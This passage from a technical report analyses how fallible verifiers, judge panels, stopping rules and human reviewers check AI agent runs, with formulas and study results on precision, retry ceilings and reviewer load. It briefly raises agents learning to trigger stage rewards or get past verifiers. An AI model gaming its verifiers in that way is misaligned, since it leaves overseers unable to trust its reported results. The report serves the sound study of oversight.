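Only part of this system is formally checked, however. Lean can check whether a set of conditions is enough to show that a stage is complete, but language models still write the formal version of the plan, divide up the run and judge conditions that need interpretation, such as whether a fix addresses the cause of a bug. If a model wrongly judges that it does, Lean accepts that as a fact.

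Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review these judgments in 1,200 training runs. It found errors in 8.0% of the formal conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The researchers checked 180 of its reviews and disagreed with only one. The agents improved despite these errors, but the safety of the stage rewards depends on whether an agent can learn to cause them. Average error rates over past runs do not measure that.

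## How much does a fallible verifier improve results in use?

When a verifier accepts a run, the chance that the run is correct depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the agent succeeds overall.

### The chance that an accepted run is correct

Let p be the agent's success rate, t the share of correct runs that the verifier passes, and f the share of failed runs that it passes (the false positive rate). Of all runs, a share pt is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is failed but accepted. So

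P(correct, given accepted) = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is the precision defined earlier, written in terms of three rates. The table gives it for two of the web-agent checkers that Rosset and colleagues measured. The Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 had t = 0.68 and f = 0.01, and the older WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o had t = 0.76 and f = 0.45.

| Agent's success rate | Correct, if the Universal Verifier accepts | Correct, if the WebVoyager judge accepts |
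|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 53% |
| 10% | 88% | 16% |

The WebVoyager judge accepts more of the correct runs than the Universal Verifier does, but its acceptance is weak evidence that a run is correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a run is correct by t/f, where t is the share of correct runs the verifier accepts and f is the share of incorrect runs it accepts. This ratio is 68 for the Universal Verifier and about 1.7 for the WebVoyager judge.

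When f is small, a small error in measuring it changes the results a lot. The Universal Verifier's test was too small to rule out a true f of 5%. If f is 5%, the 98% in the table falls to 90%, and the 88% falls to 60%.

For a single attempt at each task, the formula is exact if p, t and f are the averages for the runs in question. Using it to predict the results of repeated attempts also requires assuming that the attempts are independent, that all tasks are equally hard, and that the error rates stay fixed. The error rates can shift when the agent changes, as the previous section described.

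### Why retrying has a ceiling

An agent can keep trying until the verifier accepts a run. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. The chance that the user ends up with a correct run within N attempts is then

S = (pt ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the precision from the formula above, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts something, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore raise the chance that the user gets an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the results are as follows.

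| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier | Universal Verifier | WebVoyager judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% | 16% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 16% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, is an early statement of this limit. If the verifier never passes a failed run (f = 0), as with a proof checker, the ceiling is 100%, and wrongly rejecting a correct run only means that more attempts are needed. If f is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because every extra attempt is another chance for a failure to pass.

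Stroebl and colleagues tested the limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They had models write many solutions to each task, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked these with much more thorough tests. The solutions that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some models, such a solution was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy, however many times it retries. The study used short functions and older models, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions.

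### When some tasks are much harder than others

Retrying works less well when problems vary in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. With the measured success rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

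Retrying hard tasks also adds failures to the accepted runs. Consider an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half, checked by a verifier with t = 0.68 and f = 0.01. With one attempt per task, 98% of accepted runs are correct, as in the first table. The agent retries a task only if the verifier has rejected every earlier attempt, so the tasks it retries are increasingly the impossible ones. The share of accepted runs that are correct falls to 91% with up to 10 attempts per task and 61% with up to 100. With no limit, it falls to 50%, because the verifier eventually accepts a failure on every impossible task.

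This is why stopping early can be better even if more attempts would take no time or money. If a wrong result does the user C times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a run is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C). For C = 4, that threshold is 80%, and the agent in the example should give up after four attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real models. With C = 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models they examined, and for large enough C it was zero. When C was small, the best number varied a lot between models.

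A developer can also choose the run with the highest score instead of the first one accepted. Iyengar shows that the ceiling is then the verifier's precision at the top of its score range. This may be higher or lower than its average precision, depending on how many of its highest-scoring verdicts are wrong. Real selection methods still fall well short of a perfect choice, as Zou and colleagues found in their tests.

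### Combining verifiers

If one verifier's approval isn't enough, a developer can require two. Suppose each passes 80% of correct runs and 20% of failed ones, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time. A run approved by one verifier has a 73% probability of being correct. If the verifiers' errors are independent, approval by both raises this to 91%, because each approval multiplies the odds that the run is correct by t/f, which is 4 here. If the second verifier always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability stays at 73%.

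Real judges are closer to the second case than one might hope. The estimate in the previous section that nine judge models carry about two independent votes' worth of information comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges, from seven model families, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of votes is

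k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The nine-member panel was right on 72.0% of the main set of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share.

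*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can even lower precision. In an invented example, a judge passes every correct answer on 90% of calls. It always rejects 70% of the wrong answers, but passes the other 30% on four calls out of five. With one call, it passes 90% of correct answers (t = 0.90) and 24% of wrong ones (f = 0.24). With a majority vote over many calls, t rises to nearly 1, but f rises to 0.30 because the vote passes all the wrong answers that usually fool the judge. If 40% of answers are correct, precision falls from 71% to 69%. Iyengar found that real judges behave this way on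 the MATH-500 problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

So no general rule is safe for deciding whether to add more attempts, more models or more verdicts. Iyengar proposes estimating the success and error rates from a small set of labelled attempts, then using the formula to choose. In tests on mathematics, science and code, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test.

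#### Weaver

Verifiers also differ in quality, so weak ones can outvote good ones when all votes count equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy, using very few labelled answers.

Weaver first converts all scores to pass or fail and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates the others' accuracy from how often they agree. If two verifiers' errors are independent, the share of answers that both pass is

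p t₁t₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂.

Weaver can compute this share for every pair of verifiers, and it estimates p from labels on about 1% of the questions. With enough pairs, it can solve for each verifier's t and f. It then combines the verdicts into a probability that each answer is correct and picks the answer with the highest probability.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used 33 open models as verifiers. MMLU College and MMLU Pro are sets of exam questions in many subjects.

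| How the answer is chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Equal weights, ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

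Weaver achieved about 82% of the gain possible with perfect selection, far more than the selection methods for agents described earlier. It may do less well on agent runs, because the questions here have short, definite answers and 100 attempts leave a lot of room for improvement.

This seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. One likely reason is that Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, so weighting them could change little, whereas the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points.

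Errors that verifiers share still limit Weaver. Its gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, and they attribute this to common biases on hard questions. Weaver's method for estimating accuracy also assumes that verifiers err independently, so when several make the same mistake, it can treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. In one variant, the researchers grouped questions by the share of correct answers, which a developer wouldn't know in ordinary use.

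Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so a model with 400 million parameters was trained to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and, based on the published totals, cut the computation for each question by about 97%.

### Stopping a run with a limit on false alarms

*E-valuator* proposes a way to turn the scores a verifier gives after each step into a rule for stopping a run, with a provable limit on false alarms. A false alarm here means stopping a correct run, which this report has so far called a false negative.

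The method needs a set of finished runs with the verifier's scores and the correct labels, and splits it in two. On the first part, it trains a simple classifier for each step. The classifier takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the chance g that the run will succeed. The method converts this to

M = ((1 − g) ÷ g) × (π ÷ (1 − π)),

where π is the share of correct runs in the set. M estimates how many times likelier these scores are in a failed run than in a correct one. If 60% of runs are correct and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

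The method uses the second part of the data to set the cut-off. It takes only the correct runs and records the highest value that M reached in each. If there are 100 such values, it puts the cut-off at the 96th in ascending order, to be 95% sure of stopping at most 10% of correct runs. The 90th value would leave no margin for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

In use, the developer calculates M after each step and stops the run as soon as M exceeds the cut-off. Because the cut-off comes from the highest value of M in each whole run, the limit holds regardless of how many steps a run takes or how often the developer checks.

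#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds even if the verifier is poor or the classifier is wrong, as long as new correct runs resemble the ones used to set the cut-off and those runs were labelled correctly. If the agent, its tasks or the verifier changes, it no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the average over all correct runs, so the method could stop far more than 10% of the correct runs on hard tasks and far fewer on easy ones.

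A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed failures. A rule that never stops a run has no false alarms but catches no failures, and *E-valuator* reduces to this rule when it has too little data. It needs at least 29 correct runs for the 10% limit at 95% confidence. In the method's earlier results on HotpotQA, where the false-alarm limit was 40%, 69% of correct runs and 22% of failed runs got through (t = 0.69 and f = 0.22 in the formula at the start of this section). At those rates, if the agent succeeds 40% of the time, only 68% of the runs that get through are correct, and if it succeeds 10% of the time, only 26% are.

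The choice of M affects this second error rate. A cut-off set in the same way on the verifier's raw scores also kept false alarms within the limit, but it caught only 36% of failed runs instead of 78%.

A developer who cares more about missed failures can set the cut-off using failed runs instead of correct ones. Limiting missed failures to 1% with 95% confidence would take at least 299 labelled failures, and the rule might then reject many correct runs. The guarantee would also hold only if future failures resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the agent is learning to get past the verifier.

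Stopping early saves some computation. On MATH, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. That is barely better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would keep about 84% of the accuracy. The best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The six test sets contain mathematics problems and factual questions, so the results are weak evidence about runs with hundreds of steps.

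### When to send a run to a person

A human check is worth its cost if

(chance that the run is wrong) × (chance that the person notices) × (cost of the mistake)

is greater than the cost of the review. Take a mistake that would cost $500 and a reviewer who notices 80% of mistakes. If an accepted run has a 12% chance of being wrong, as with the Universal Verifier and the weaker agent in the first table, a review saves $48 on average. If the chance is 2%, it saves $8. A $30 review is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. For actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment, the review has to come before the agent acts.

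It can also be worth checking rejected runs. With the Universal Verifier and an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, about one rejected run in six is correct. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, about one in 29 is correct, so it's usually better to let the agent try again.

Developers often have a person look when judges disagree, but this misses errors that the judges share, such as the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong in Kohli's experiment. Having people check a random sample of accepted runs helps catch these errors, because the sample doesn't depend on whether the judges disagreed. If reviewers find no mistakes in 299 such runs, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted runs contain a mistake that the reviewers would notice.

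Reviewers also miss errors, and their work takes time. At the pace of the experts who labelled the Who&When failures, reviewing 100 runs would take 45 hours, though those experts had to find the step responsible for each failure, which is harder than giving a verdict.

### The load on reviewers

Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes). By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and active developers averaged 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

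The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

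Because the total also grew, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The doubled load makes it less likely that these approvals followed a careful reading, though some may have.

AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So human review fell because volume grew across the whole company, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less attention than other code.

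*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations and found that pull requests with traces of AI use typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

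Some developers also use AI to decide where to focus their attention. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 25% had used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13% to decide which pull requests to read first. The survey provides no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a growing volume of reviews.

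The company that He and colleagues studied saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are coarse measures from one company with generous AI budgets, and they miss bugs that nobody has found yet. The study didn't measure how often the automated reviewers approved faulty code, so their f is unknown.
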